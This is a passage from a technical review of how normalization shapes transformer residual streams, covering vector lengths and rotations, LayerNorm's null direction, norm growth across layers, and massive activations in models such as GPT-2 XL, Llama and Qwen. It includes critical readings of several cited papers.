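They also report that normalization reduces the standard deviation of the lengths by a factor of 10 to 100, but the table gives factors outside that range for Llama-3-8B (5) and GPT-Neo (about 155). A standard deviation also shrinks automatically when all the vectors get shorter. As a percentage of the average length, it falls from 44 to 2 percent in Llama-2-7B but only from 5 to 4 percent in GPT-Neo, whose residual vectors were already similar in length.

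*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports less variation among raw residual vectors than the 26 and 44 percent in these two Llama models. The measurements use the last token of 5,918 question-answer pairs in eight models. From the fourth layer on, the spread within a layer was at most 14.6 percent, and the more dispersed layers were in Gemma-2-2B (2024) and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025. In Llama-3.2-1B (2024), the spread ranged from 0.5 to 7.2 percent.

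The choice of tokens probably explains much of the gap. Gupta and colleagues included every token, and a few activations with lengths in the thousands can inflate the standard deviation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that in Llama and Qwen models the first token has its own distribution of lengths and the spread settles after the first few positions. In Gemma, lengths varied more in many layers. The paper attributes this to Gemma's extra normalizations, but that is a guess until someone compares Gemma with an otherwise identical model that lacks them.

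For a vector with independent Gaussian coordinates, the relative spread of the length is about $1/\sqrt{2d}$, or 1.1 percent at $d = 4096$. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) tested whether residual vectors follow this scaling in models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The spread fell with width as $d^{-0.50 \pm 0.18}$, which matches the predicted exponent of −0.5. This is weak support for the scaling because the widths only run from 2,304 to 8,192, there were 40 prompts per model, and the error bar is wide. The paper also notes that the length is unevenly distributed among the coordinates, so the matching exponent doesn't mean that the coordinates are alike.

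For ordinary tokens, block inputs lie in a thin shell. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) plotted the lengths of block inputs after RMSNorm for tokens with massive activations. In Llama 3.1 (2024), these lengths keep increasing after the layer where the massive activations appear, while in Qwen3 (2025) they peak sharply at that layer.

### The gain turns the vectors

Gupta and colleagues also measured the angle of rotation from the residual vector to the block input, and the angle between the residual vector and the uniform direction. For random directions, the angle would average 90 degrees, and the last column gives its standard deviation.

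| Model | Rotation, attention | Rotation, feed-forward | Angle to uniform direction | Chance spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 30.5° | 32.7° | 101.5° ± 3.2° | 1.4° |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 49.1° | 52.8° | 89.6° ± 1.8° | 1.3° |
| GPT-J 6B | 19.6° | – | 88.7° ± 1.7° | 0.9° |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12.4° | 21.7° | 89.9° ± 1.8° | 1.3° |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.0° | 28.7° | 89.3° ± 1.6° | 0.9° |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.1° | 23.5° | 89.5° ± 0.15° | 0.9° |
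| Llama-3-8B | 19.6° | 24.6° | 90.0° ± 0.15° | 0.9° |

The rotations range from 11 to 53 degrees. Dividing a vector by a positive number can't turn it, so in the Llama models the gain does all the rotating. How far it turns a vector depends on how unequal the gains are. Let $w_i = \hat{x}_i^2/d$ be the share of the squared length in coordinate $i$, and let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the gains, weighted by these shares. Then the rotation angle $\alpha$ and the length of the block input $y$ satisfy

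$$\tan\alpha = \frac{s}{m}, \qquad \|y\| = \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{m^2 + s^2}$$

provided $m$ is positive. If all gains are equal, $s$ is zero and the vector keeps its direction. Treating Llama-3-8B's averages as one typical vector, its attention gains have a weighted mean of about 0.43 and a standard deviation of about 0.15.

In the LayerNorm models, subtracting the mean also rotates the vector, by the difference between 90 degrees and its angle to the uniform direction. This rotation is 11.5 degrees for an average GPT-2 XL vector and usually a degree or two in the other four models, so the gain and bias also cause most of the rotation in those four. Rotations are larger for the feed-forward blocks than for the attention blocks in all six models that have both. Within a model, the rotations vary by less than 2 degrees, so all tokens rotate by nearly the same amount, though not necessarily in the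 same direction.

Folding the gain into the next weight matrix would remove the rotation in the Llama models without changing their predictions, but the gain is useful in training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, trained 120-million-parameter Llama-style models with and without gains. Removing the gains raised the final loss by 0.028 at the same peak learning rate, and by 0.015 after they retuned the learning rate for the model without gains.

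Wang and colleagues' explanation is that gains speed up learning. With a gain, the weights that act on coordinate $j$ are effectively $g_j w_j$, where $w_j$ is a column of the weight matrix. Gradient descent changes both factors, so the product can move faster than the column would alone. They prove this for a simplified linear model that starts with gains of 1 and zero weights, where the loss is lower with gains than without them at every later time. The proof doesn't cover a full transformer.

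### How large the mean component is

In six of the seven models, the average angle between the residual vectors and the uniform direction is within 1.3 degrees of 90. The measured spreads are too small for this average to result from large positive and negative components cancelling. Taken at face value, the spreads imply that the mean component accounts for about 0.1 percent of the squared length in the LayerNorm models other than GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues conclude that mean subtraction is redundant at inference because there is nothing to remove.

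GPT-2 XL is the exception, with an average angle of 101.5 degrees to the all-ones vector. That is eight standard deviations from the 90 degrees expected for random vectors. The mean component makes up about 4 percent of the squared length, against 0.06 percent for random vectors. A single huge coordinate can't explain this, because a vector with all its length in one coordinate is only 1.4 degrees from perpendicular to the all-ones vector at this width. A vector needs more than 60 nonzero coordinates for its mean component to reach 4 percent of its squared length.

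The Llama spread of 0.15 degrees, by contrast, is surprisingly small, at a sixth of what chance would give. Gupta and colleagues interpret it as a sign that RMSNorm models are even more orthogonal to the uniform direction than LayerNorm models. Averaging over layers doesn't seem to explain the small spread, because they describe the same small variance in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B alone.

Training also doesn't seem to have specifically suppressed the mean. If it had, the gain, which turns the vectors by about 20 degrees, should bring some of the mean back and widen the spread to around 0.3 degrees, but the measured spread after normalization is still 0.15 degrees. If nearly all token vectors pointed the same way, the spread would be small both before and after normalization, but their cosine similarity would have to be about 0.97.

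The LayerNorm spreads are also hard to explain. In Pythia-6.9B, the spread is 1.58 degrees before normalization and 1.57 after. It should be much smaller after, because the subtraction removes the mean exactly and a gain that turned a random vector by 11 degrees would restore a spread of only about 0.2 degrees. Until someone repeats the measurement, the averages are safer evidence than the spreads.

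### LayerNorm's null direction in trained models

After any one LayerNorm, all tokens have the same component along the null direction $(1/g_1, \dots, 1/g_d)$, which is perpendicular to the hyperplane of block inputs. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, checked this on trained models. They computed the direction in which the vectors after the final normalization vary least across tokens, and compared it with the null direction calculated from the gains.

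Across eight checkpoints of Pythia-1B (2023) between the first training step and step 143,000, the cosine between the two directions was 0.998 to 1.000. The gains start at 1, so the null direction starts as the uniform direction, then tilts away during training. By the end, the cosine between the measured direction and the uniform direction had dropped to 0.991, a tilt of about 8 degrees.

*Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes that most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, while classical vision transformers keep LayerNorm. So the other LayerNorm models in the test, apart from Pythia-160M (2023), process images or video. Some tilt much further. The measured direction is about 58 degrees from uniform in DINOv2-base (2023) and almost perpendicular to uniform in ViT-B/16 (2020). In all nine LayerNorm models, the measured direction still matches the one calculated from the gains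 to at least 0.9999.

The null direction follows from LayerNorm's formula, so any correctly measured model would pass this test. Passing mainly confirms that the recording and arithmetic were right. Shirodkar and Narayanan point out that, in fine-tuning, a weight update that depends only on the input's component along the null direction can only add a bias, because that component is the same for every token.

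RMSNorm has no such direction. *Dead Directions* (2026), Shirodkar's companion theory paper, proves this with a counterexample. If the residual vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the variance of coordinate $i$ after RMSNorm is $g_i^2$, so no direction has zero variance unless a gain is zero. In five RMSNorm models from 2026 (two Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.5-4B and two Qwen3.6 models), the least-varying direction had a cosine of at most 0.10 with $(1/g_1, \dots, 1/g_d)$ and at most 0.035 with the uniform direction. So the uniform direction isn't the least-varying one in these models, but the cosines don't measure the size of the mean component, which Gupta and colleagues measured for Llama 2 and 3.

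Shirodkar and Narayanan also claim that training creates directions about a thousand times "deader" than the null direction. In the first attention input of Pythia-70M (2023), they report a mean square of 2.40 along the null direction and a smallest mean square along any direction of 0.00196. This comparison looks mistaken. The variance along the null direction is zero in any LayerNorm model, so the 2.40 must be the square of a constant, which comes from the learned bias. That bias is zero at initialization, which would explain why the effect appears only after training.

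Measurements of the residual stream just before the final normalization are more informative, because LayerNorm's formula guarantees nothing there. In the Pythia models, the least-varying direction at that point has a cosine of at least 0.955 with the uniform direction. The uniform direction, which LayerNorm is about to remove, is therefore the least-varying of thousands of directions, or close to it. In the self-supervised vision models, the cosine was only 0.01 to 0.06. The spread along a least-varying direction should be well below chance, so the Pythia result is also hard to reconcile with the wide spreads that Gupta and colleagues report for Pythia, although the model sizes differ and their figures average over layers.

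### Does a near-zero mean make the subtraction redundant?

Gupta and colleagues go further and call mean subtraction dispensable "both during inference and for training". The measurements make this plausible for inference in six of the models, because omitting the subtraction would rotate a typical vector by a degree or two at most. In GPT-2 XL, it would change the block inputs considerably more.

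The five LayerNorm models are poor evidence of whether subtracting the mean helps training. The mean component has no effect on what any block in such a model computes, as Jiang and colleagues proved, or on the final output. Its size therefore doesn't affect the loss, and training doesn't directly push it up or down. GPT-2 XL could accumulate a sizeable mean without increasing its loss, and the other four could end up with means near zero whether or not the subtraction had helped them learn.

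Weight decay could plausibly shrink the mean. The weights that write to the stream get no gradient from the loss along the uniform direction, but weight decay still pulls them slightly toward zero at each step. Over a long run, this could gradually remove the part of the weights that writes a mean. The argument is only approximate for common optimizers, which rescale each coordinate of the gradient separately. It would fit the low variance in Pythia but doesn't explain why the vision models differ. Shirodkar and Narayanan attribute that difference to the training objective, but they didn't test this by changing only the objective.

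The Llama models are better evidence, since their blocks can use the mean and they were trained without mean subtraction. They work well, and their residual vectors have almost no mean component. But without the subtraction, nothing obvious distinguishes the uniform direction from any other, so a small component is what we would expect by chance. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a large component would have been more surprising. These two RMSNorm models show that a model can work well without mean subtraction, but they don't rule out that subtraction would have improved them.

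LayerNorm and RMSNorm also behave the same at initialization. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) analyses networks with random weights and finds that individual coordinates can have nonzero averages, but these are symmetric around zero and cancel across the layer, so LayerNorm has no mean to subtract. Any difference between them would have to develop during training, but Gupta and colleagues examined only trained models.

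The case for keeping mean subtraction relies mostly on older work. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* cites research from 1990 onwards in which centring activations made networks easier to optimize, and warns that simply replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm may disrupt training. The paper's exact replacement for LayerNorm also reproduces LayerNorm's gradients throughout training, so a developer can keep any benefit of centring and still save the computation.

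*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) calculates how much LayerNorm's mean subtraction reduces the effective complexity of the weight matrix that follows. It uses the local learning coefficient, a Bayesian measure of complexity that equals half the number of parameters when none are redundant. Mean subtraction makes one combination of weights per output useless, so the coefficient drops by $m/2$ for a matrix with $m$ outputs, while RMSNorm causes no such drop. With input width $d$, the matrix has $md$ weights, so the loss is one part in $d$, or about 0.02 percent at a width of 4096.

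*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compared LayerNorm and RMSNorm in a small training experiment on logical deduction tasks and found little difference. In three of four setups, their accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other. In the fourth, RMSNorm reached 92.5 percent on problems unlike the training data, against 79.9 percent for LayerNorm, which the paper calls a slight advantage. Turning off weight decay for the normalization parameters had a much larger effect, reducing accuracy to about 50 percent, the level of guessing, with both normalizations.

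## Measurements of how the residual stream grows across layers

Gupta and colleagues averaged residual lengths over all layers, which hides how the length changes with depth. Each block adds a vector $f$ to the residual vector $x$, and expanding the square gives the new length:

$$\|x+f\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 2\,x\cdot f + \|f\|^2$$

The last term always lengthens the stream. The middle term is positive if the update points partly along $x$, zero if it is orthogonal to $x$, and negative if it points partly against $x$.

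### Three patterns of growth

Suppose every update has the same length $s$. If each update is orthogonal to the current sum, the sum's squared length rises by $s^2$ per block, so its length grows roughly as the square root of the number of blocks. If each update points in the same direction as the sum, the sum's length grows linearly, by $s$ per block.

Now suppose that each update's length is a fixed fraction $r$ of the stream's current length, and that the cosine between the two is always $c$. Then

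$$\|x+f\| = \|x\|\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}$$

Every block multiplies the stream's length by the same factor, so the length grows exponentially. The updates don't have to align with the stream for this to happen, but alignment changes the growth rate. If $r$, the ratio of the update's length to the stream's, is 0.3, the factor is 1.3 for aligned updates and 1.044 for orthogonal ones. The length stays constant only if the cosine between the update and the stream is $-r/2$, which is −0.15 here.

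The table shows these cases for a stream that starts at length 10 and receives a first update of length 3. A 32-layer model makes 64 updates.

| Updates | Length after 16 | Length after 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, orthogonal | 15.6 | 26 |
| Fixed length, aligned | 58 | 202 |
| 30% of current length, orthogonal | 19.9 | 158 |
| 30% of current length, aligned | 665 | about 200 million |

The second and third rows end fairly close together, so a model's total growth isn't enough to tell which pattern it follows. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of the length against depth, where exponential growth appears as a straight line.

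Real updates are usually only partly aligned with the residual stream. If each update has length $s$ and a constant positive cosine $c$ with the stream, the stream's norm grows roughly as the square root of depth at first, then linearly once it is much larger than $s/(2c)$. For a cosine of 0.1, $s/(2c)$ is five update lengths.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes exponential growth of the residual stream $x$ to updates $f$ that are roughly aligned with it. But the paper's formula multiplies the stream's length by $\sqrt{1 + \|f\|^2/\|x\|^2}$, which omits the dot product of $x$ and $f$ and so describes orthogonal updates. For aligned updates, the factor is $1 + \|f\|/\|x\|$. In both cases, growth is exponential only if $\|f\|/\|x\|$ stays about constant with depth, which the addition alone doesn't guarantee.

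Their data are also hard to use. The plot they cite as evidence that lengths grow shows the average distance of harmful prompts' vectors from the centre of their layer, which measures spread rather than length. They give lengths of 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at layer 31 for Llama-3.2-1B, but that model appears to have only 16 layers. The layer numbers may count blocks, or the lengths may come from another model.

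### Growth in GPT-2 XL

The clearest measurements of exponential growth come from Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. They ran dozens of short texts, most of them written by GPT-4 to resemble GPT-2's training data, through GPT-2 XL and recorded the norm of every residual vector. They excluded the first position from their averages because it always held an end-of-text token, which behaved differently.

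The average length grew by about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41 of the model's 48 layers, or nearly fivefold in total. At the same rate, it would grow about eightfold over all 48 layers.

Their software rewrites a model's weights so that the residual stream has zero mean, as in Jiang and colleagues' conversion. The lengths therefore exclude the mean component, but this shortens an average GPT-2 XL vector by only about 2 percent.

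Heimersheim and Turner also plotted other GPT-2 models and models from the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. In most, the residual stream's norm grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. In the two smallest, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 small, it grew faster than exponentially. In some models from EleutherAI, which made GPT-Neo and Pythia, the norm fell near the final layer, which surprised the researchers.

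A commenter pointed out that all of these decreases occur in the last two layers, and suspected that EleutherAI's different tokenizer caused them. But the commenter would have expected a similar effect in the first layer, and the plots don't show one.

### Where the larger updates come from

A block can't simply scale its output to the length of the residual stream, because normalization has removed that length from its input. Heimersheim and Turner considered two ways outputs could still grow with depth. Later blocks could have weights that produce larger outputs, or some property that survives normalization, such as the number of features in the vector, could increase with depth and make the outputs longer.

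For the attention blocks, they measured the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of the combined value and output matrix for each of the 25 attention heads in a layer. If a random input has independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared length of the matrix's output equals the square of this norm. The norms grew exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the lengths of the real attention outputs.

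Normalized random vectors fed into the feed-forward block of every layer produced outputs that grew exponentially from layer 30 to layer 43, at the same rate as the outputs for real inputs. Since the random inputs had the same distribution at every layer, the growth had to come from the weights.

This is good evidence that at least part of the growth comes from the weights, but the match isn't exact. For a random input, the summed output of all heads in an attention block had a norm about 5 times that of the real output. In the feed-forward blocks, random vectors activated about 4 times as many neurons as real residual vectors did.

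None of the feed-forward weight matrices grew at the expected rate, either, but the fraction of active neurons did rise exponentially between layer 5 and about layer 20. The trend also appeared with random inputs, so the weights cause it. They do so through their interaction with the activation function rather than through the size of any one matrix.

The software had also folded the gains into the weight matrices, so these tests can't separate growing gains from growing matrices. Srivastava and Kanan later found that gains grow with depth in 16 other models, which makes it plausible that the gains contribute to the residual stream's growth.

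### Overshadowing old content instead of cancelling it

Heimersheim and Turner suggest that growth is useful because it makes old information fade. Suppose the stream contains a vector $v$ that later blocks no longer use. To erase it, a block must write $-v$. But normalization has multiplied $v$ by $\sqrt{d}/\|x\|$ in the block's input, and the block doesn't receive $\|x\|$, so it can't compute how long $-v$ should be. The block can instead write new content at a larger scale, which doesn't require that length.

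They treat the first position and padding positions as partial support because lengths there follow a different curve. These positions can't attend to any others, so their vectors are always the same apart from the effect of position. A block could therefore learn the exact length in advance and cancel old content precisely.

The general argument looks weaker with these numbers. At 4.5 percent growth per layer, the relative size of $v$ halves only about every 16 layers. Cancelling could be much faster, because if a block assumes an average $\|x\|$, its percentage error is only the percentage by which the real length differs from that average. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 16 percent of the average length. If the block can detect $v$ reliably, it could remove all but about 16 percent of it from a typical token in one step, while overshadowing would take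 about 40 layers to do the same.

In the comments, one reader objected that the measurements show how the stream grows but not why. Heimersheim agreed that they had evidence for the mechanism but only a guess about its purpose.

Another reader, Zach Furman, argued that exponential growth is natural because the same kind of step repeats many times, which is also why gradients vanish or explode in deep networks. Heimersheim replied that pre-norm models avoid vanishing gradients because every block's output connects directly to the stream. Furman accepted this but still expected some connection, which he hadn't worked out.

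A third proposal was that training mainly changes the last layers, which would leave them with larger weights. The commenter supported this with a toy simulation and initially claimed that it showed exponential growth, but withdrew that claim after Heimersheim questioned it.

The residual stream grew in a similar way in OPT and GPT-Neo models, despite a fairly strong weight decay of 0.1. This is weaker evidence that growth is useful than it first seemed. Heimersheim and Turner later added that developers often exempt the gains from weight decay, in which case weight decay doesn't penalize growth through the gains.

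One commenter suggested a more direct test, which divides the residual stream by 1.045 at every layer before adding that layer's output. Old content would then fade without larger weights. If the stream grows in order to make old content fade, training a model this way should reduce the need for larger weights in later layers. Nobody in the discussion reported running this test.

### How far each layer turns the stream

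Blocks receive little more than the direction of the residual vector, so an update affects later blocks mainly by how far it turns that vector. Suppose the two blocks of a layer together add a vector that is orthogonal to the stream and $r$ times as long. Growth of 4.5 percent per layer then requires $\sqrt{1 + r^2} = 1.045$, which gives $r = 0.30$. This update would turn the stream by $\arctan 0.30$, or about 17 degrees.

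Updates aligned with the stream could produce the same growth with $r = 0.045$ and without turning it. Heimersheim and Turner found that adding the measured outputs as if they were uncorrelated with the stream gave far too little growth in GPT-2 XL. The outputs must therefore be shorter than 0.30 times the stream's length and partly aligned with it, which puts the turn below 17 degrees. For example, $r = 0.2$ with a cosine of 0.13 also gives 4.5 percent growth, but turns the stream by 11 degrees. At GPT-2 XL's width of 1,600, a cosine of 0.13 is five standard deviations above the average for random directions.

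With fixed-length orthogonal updates, the turn gets smaller with depth. The hundredth update turns the sum by less than 6 degrees. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ResiDual*, prove a version of this under the assumption that block outputs are independent Gaussian vectors whose coordinates all have variance $\sigma^2$. Before block $k$, the stream is the sum of $k-1$ outputs, so its coordinates have variance $(k-1)\sigma^2$. Normalizing the sums before and after the block and subtracting one from the other gives a change whose coordinates have variance

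$$\omega_k^2 = \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}\left(\sqrt{k-1}+\sqrt{k}\right)} \approx \frac{1}{k}$$

A typical coordinate of the standardized vector therefore changes by about $1/\sqrt{k}$. If a model already has many blocks, adding one more changes its final output by a similarly small amount. Under post-norm, the same assumptions give a change that doesn't depend on depth.

Xie and colleagues conclude that deep pre-norm models suffer from "representation collapse", in which later blocks receive nearly the same input and can't refine it much. This goes further than the theorem, which concerns single steps. Small changes in direction accumulate over many steps. Under the theorem's assumptions, the cosine between the sum of the first $k$ outputs and the sum of the first $2k$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the second half of the model turns the stream by 45 degrees, however deep the model is.

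The assumption of equal variance is reasonable at initialization, when all blocks of a type have weights of similar size, but it doesn't fit trained GPT-2 XL, where the updates grow along with the stream. The normalization also multiplies a block's derivative by $\sqrt{d}/\|x\|$, so a late block, where $\|x\|$ is large, acts almost like the identity if its weights are of ordinary size. Weights that grow in proportion to the stream cancel this effect.

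### Relative contributions in Llama and Qwen

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B contributes to the residual stream. They ran the model on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. For each layer, they divided the length of the vector it added by the length of the residual stream vector it received, and averaged the ratios.

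The stream grew rapidly with depth, but the layers' outputs grew more slowly. The layers' contributions relative to the stream were fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for the attention blocks. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B.

Csordás and colleagues explain that, at initialization, blocks at all depths add outputs of the same expected length to a growing stream, so later outputs are smaller relative to the stream. Larger weights in later layers could compensate, but weight decay discourages them. This explanation would fit a gradual decline in relative contribution more easily than a sharp drop in the middle of the network.

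The Qwen 3 models fit the explanation less well. Later contributions stayed more stable than in Llama, especially in the 14B model. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers contributed less than the late ones. All of these models use pre-norm, so pre-norm doesn't force late contributions to be small.

They also measured the cosine between each layer's contribution and the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine started near zero, was mostly positive for the next few layers, and was then largely negative until the middle of the model. It turned positive again there, at about the same depth as the drop in relative contributions.

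The sign of the cosine between an update and the stream affects the stream's length much more than its direction. If an update is a fifth as long as the stream, a cosine of −0.1 leaves the stream's length unchanged, while a cosine of +0.1 increases it by 4 percent. The stream turns by 11 to 12 degrees in both cases.

Csordás and colleagues interpret negative cosines as erasing old features and positive ones as strengthening them. If they are right, the first half of Llama 3.1 70B does much of the cancelling that Heimersheim and Turner thought was hard. But a cosine with the whole stream is a crude measure, because fully erasing a feature gives a cosine of only −0.1 if the feature is a tenth as long as the stream and orthogonal to the rest of it. Csordás and colleagues also caution that a layer may erase old features while writing new ones that don't show up in the cosine.

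### What a small contribution shows about usefulness

A layer whose update is small relative to the stream can turn the stream only slightly, but a slight turn can change the model's prediction. Llama 3.1 70B has a width of 8,192, so its standardized vectors have length 90.5. If a late update is orthogonal to the stream and 5 percent as long, it turns the stream by less than 3 degrees and moves the standardized vector by about 4.5.

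Suppose the output vectors of two tokens, with the final gain folded in, differ by a vector of length 1. An update that points along this difference would shift the gap between the tokens' logits by 4.5 and multiply the odds of one over the other by about 90. Few updates point exactly that way, but training can favour those that do.

When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in the second half of the model, the contributions of later layers and the predictions for later tokens changed little. However, the prediction at the current token depended on these late layers about as much as on the early ones. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and computes little that other layers reuse. Using half the layers for this could still be inefficient, but small contributions alone don't show that it is.

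A large update to the residual stream can also have little effect. If it points in exactly the same direction as the stream, it hardly changes what the next block receives. A later block may also cancel the update before any other block has used it.

### Whether residual vectors lie in a thin shell

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* claims that residual vectors themselves have nearly equal lengths, for two reasons. The length of a high-dimensional vector with roughly Gaussian coordinates varies little, and, according to the paper, the normalizations at every layer constrain the residual length.

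The claim can only hold within a layer. In GPT-2 XL, the radius of any such shell would grow about eightfold from the first layer to the last. If vectors from all layers were pooled, the standard deviation of their lengths would be about 59 percent of the average length, even if all vectors within each layer had the same length. Gupta and colleagues report a much smaller figure for this model, 16 percent, which must mainly reflect differences between tokens within a layer.

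Pre-norm models normalize a copy of the residual vector and leave the original unchanged, so the architectural reason is mostly wrong for them. Normalization does indirectly limit how long the stream can become, because a block with fixed weights and an input of limited length can only produce an output of limited length. But this limit doesn't make all tokens' residual vectors equal in length. In the table of growth patterns, updates of the same fixed length produce streams of length 26 or 202, depending only on their alignment.

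The statistical reason is more plausible, but most measured spreads are larger than the $1/\sqrt{2d}$ expected for $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates. GPT-Neo's spread of 5 percent is what about 200 such coordinates would give, although the model's width is around 2,000, and GPT-2 XL's 16 percent corresponds to about 20. These counts aren't estimates of how many dimensions the models use, because real differences between tokens also add to the spread.

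The shells may look thinner because the paper's geometric measurements use only the last token of each prompt. In its most constrained prompt set, the printed examples all end with the words "Final answer:". Vectors for the same final token after similar instructions should have similar lengths even if high-dimensional statistics play no role. A better test would measure many different tokens in ordinary text and report the spread in length for each layer separately.

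So for ordinary tokens in many models, a fairly thin shell at each layer is a reasonable description of the measurements.

### How averages and the first token change the curves

The first token can distort a mean growth curve because it is often a spike token, with a residual vector far longer than the others. Suppose a text has 100 tokens. The first has length 1,000 at every layer, while the other 99 grow from 10 to 80. The median length grows eightfold, as the 99 tokens do, but the mean grows only about 4.5-fold, from 19.9 to 89.2.

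The first token's residual vector suddenly becomes much longer at one layer. If its length jumps from 10 to 1,000 there while the others barely change, the mean length doubles and the median hardly moves. On a logarithmic plot of the mean, such a jump followed by a flat stretch could hide steady exponential growth in the other tokens' vectors.

Where the first token's vector is already long, its relative contribution (the length of the update divided by the length of the current vector) is close to zero, which lowers the average over 100 tokens by at most 1 percent. But a single update 300 times as long as the first token's current vector would raise that average by 3, which is far more than the ratio for an ordinary token. Csordás and colleagues cut off their plots for several models at 1.5 to keep them readable, so those plots don't show how large the highest averages were.

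Using only the last token, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids this problem but describes just one position in each prompt. It is safer to plot the first token separately and give the median of the rest, or the mean without the first token, as Heimersheim and Turner did. Leaving out the first token may not remove every spike, because later tokens can also carry massive activations.

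## How massive activations and outlier dimensions distort the sphere

RMSNorm puts every standardized vector on the sphere, but one or two huge coordinates can determine its position there. When they do, the thousands of other coordinates, which hold most of what the model has computed about the token, hardly affect the block input. These extreme coordinates are either massive activations, which are huge values on a few tokens, or outlier dimensions, which are coordinates that are large on most tokens. They distort different measurements, and a fix that works for one can fail for the other.

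### From outlier dimensions to massive activations

In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues described outlier dimensions in BERT-sized models. BERT uses post-norm, so outlier dimensions aren't unique to pre-norm models. The same year, Timkey and van Schijndel found coordinates as large as 3,000 in GPT-2, where a few of them dominated standard measures of similarity between vectors. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues studied such coordinates in larger models because they make it hard to run a model with 8-bit numbers.

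Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described the form that affects only a few tokens. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. Usually fewer than ten out of tens of millions of activations qualify. In each model below, all massive activations fall in two coordinates. The sizes listed come from one layer per model.

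| Model | Largest value | Second largest | Median | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | First token, first period or newline |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | First token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | First token, delimiters, words such as "and" and "of" |

Mingjie Sun and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions in the two Llama models. They counted a dimension as an outlier if, in over 90 of 100 texts, it exceeded 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and on more than 6 percent of the tokens. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of these dimensions carried massive activations.

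The thresholds explain part of this separation. Each text had 4,096 tokens, so two spike tokens make up only 0.05 percent of a text, too few for a coordinate to meet the thresholds. Still, the result shows that coordinates with massive activations have ordinary values on other tokens. By contrast, the image model MAE ViT-L has no massive activations, but one of its coordinates is uniformly large across tokens.

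### Injection, transport and cancellation

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced massive activations through the blocks of Llama and Qwen models. A token that will develop these activations starts with coordinates of ordinary size. One or two early blocks then write huge values into a few of its coordinates, and the residual stream carries them onward. The middle blocks add much smaller values to the same coordinates, typically by two to three orders of magnitude. Near the end, one or more blocks write values about as large as the early ones but with the opposite sign.

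In the table, odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Blocks in total | Injected at block | Cancelled at block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

All the injecting blocks are feed-forward blocks, but attention blocks do some of the cancelling.

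The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text, so they are easier to cancel than the ordinary content Heimersheim and Turner had in mind. Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 5.5 percent of the average value in Llama 2 7B and about 1 percent in Llama 2 13B. A block that always wrote the average with the opposite sign would remove about 95 percent of a typical massive activation in the 7B model, but the remaining 140 or so would still be hundreds of times the median. Either that block must also adjust its output to the token, or later blocks must remove the rest.

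Massive activations can also return after being cancelled. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that the first token develops them again in the last two layers, but doesn't explain why.

### A quadratic form with one dominant direction

The feed-forward blocks in Llama and Qwen use a design called SwiGLU. With the gain folded into the weights, so that the block input $h$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, such a block computes

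$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\right), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU returns nearly $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and nearly zero when $z$ is large and negative. If it returned exactly $z$, each hidden unit would multiply two linear functions of $h$. Coordinate $k$ of the output would then be a quadratic form $h^\top S_k h$, where the symmetric matrix $S_k$ depends only on the weights.

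Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the $S_k$ of a spike coordinate has one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ that is orders of magnitude larger than the others. With $s$ as its unit eigenvector, the output is approximately

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2(s,h)$$

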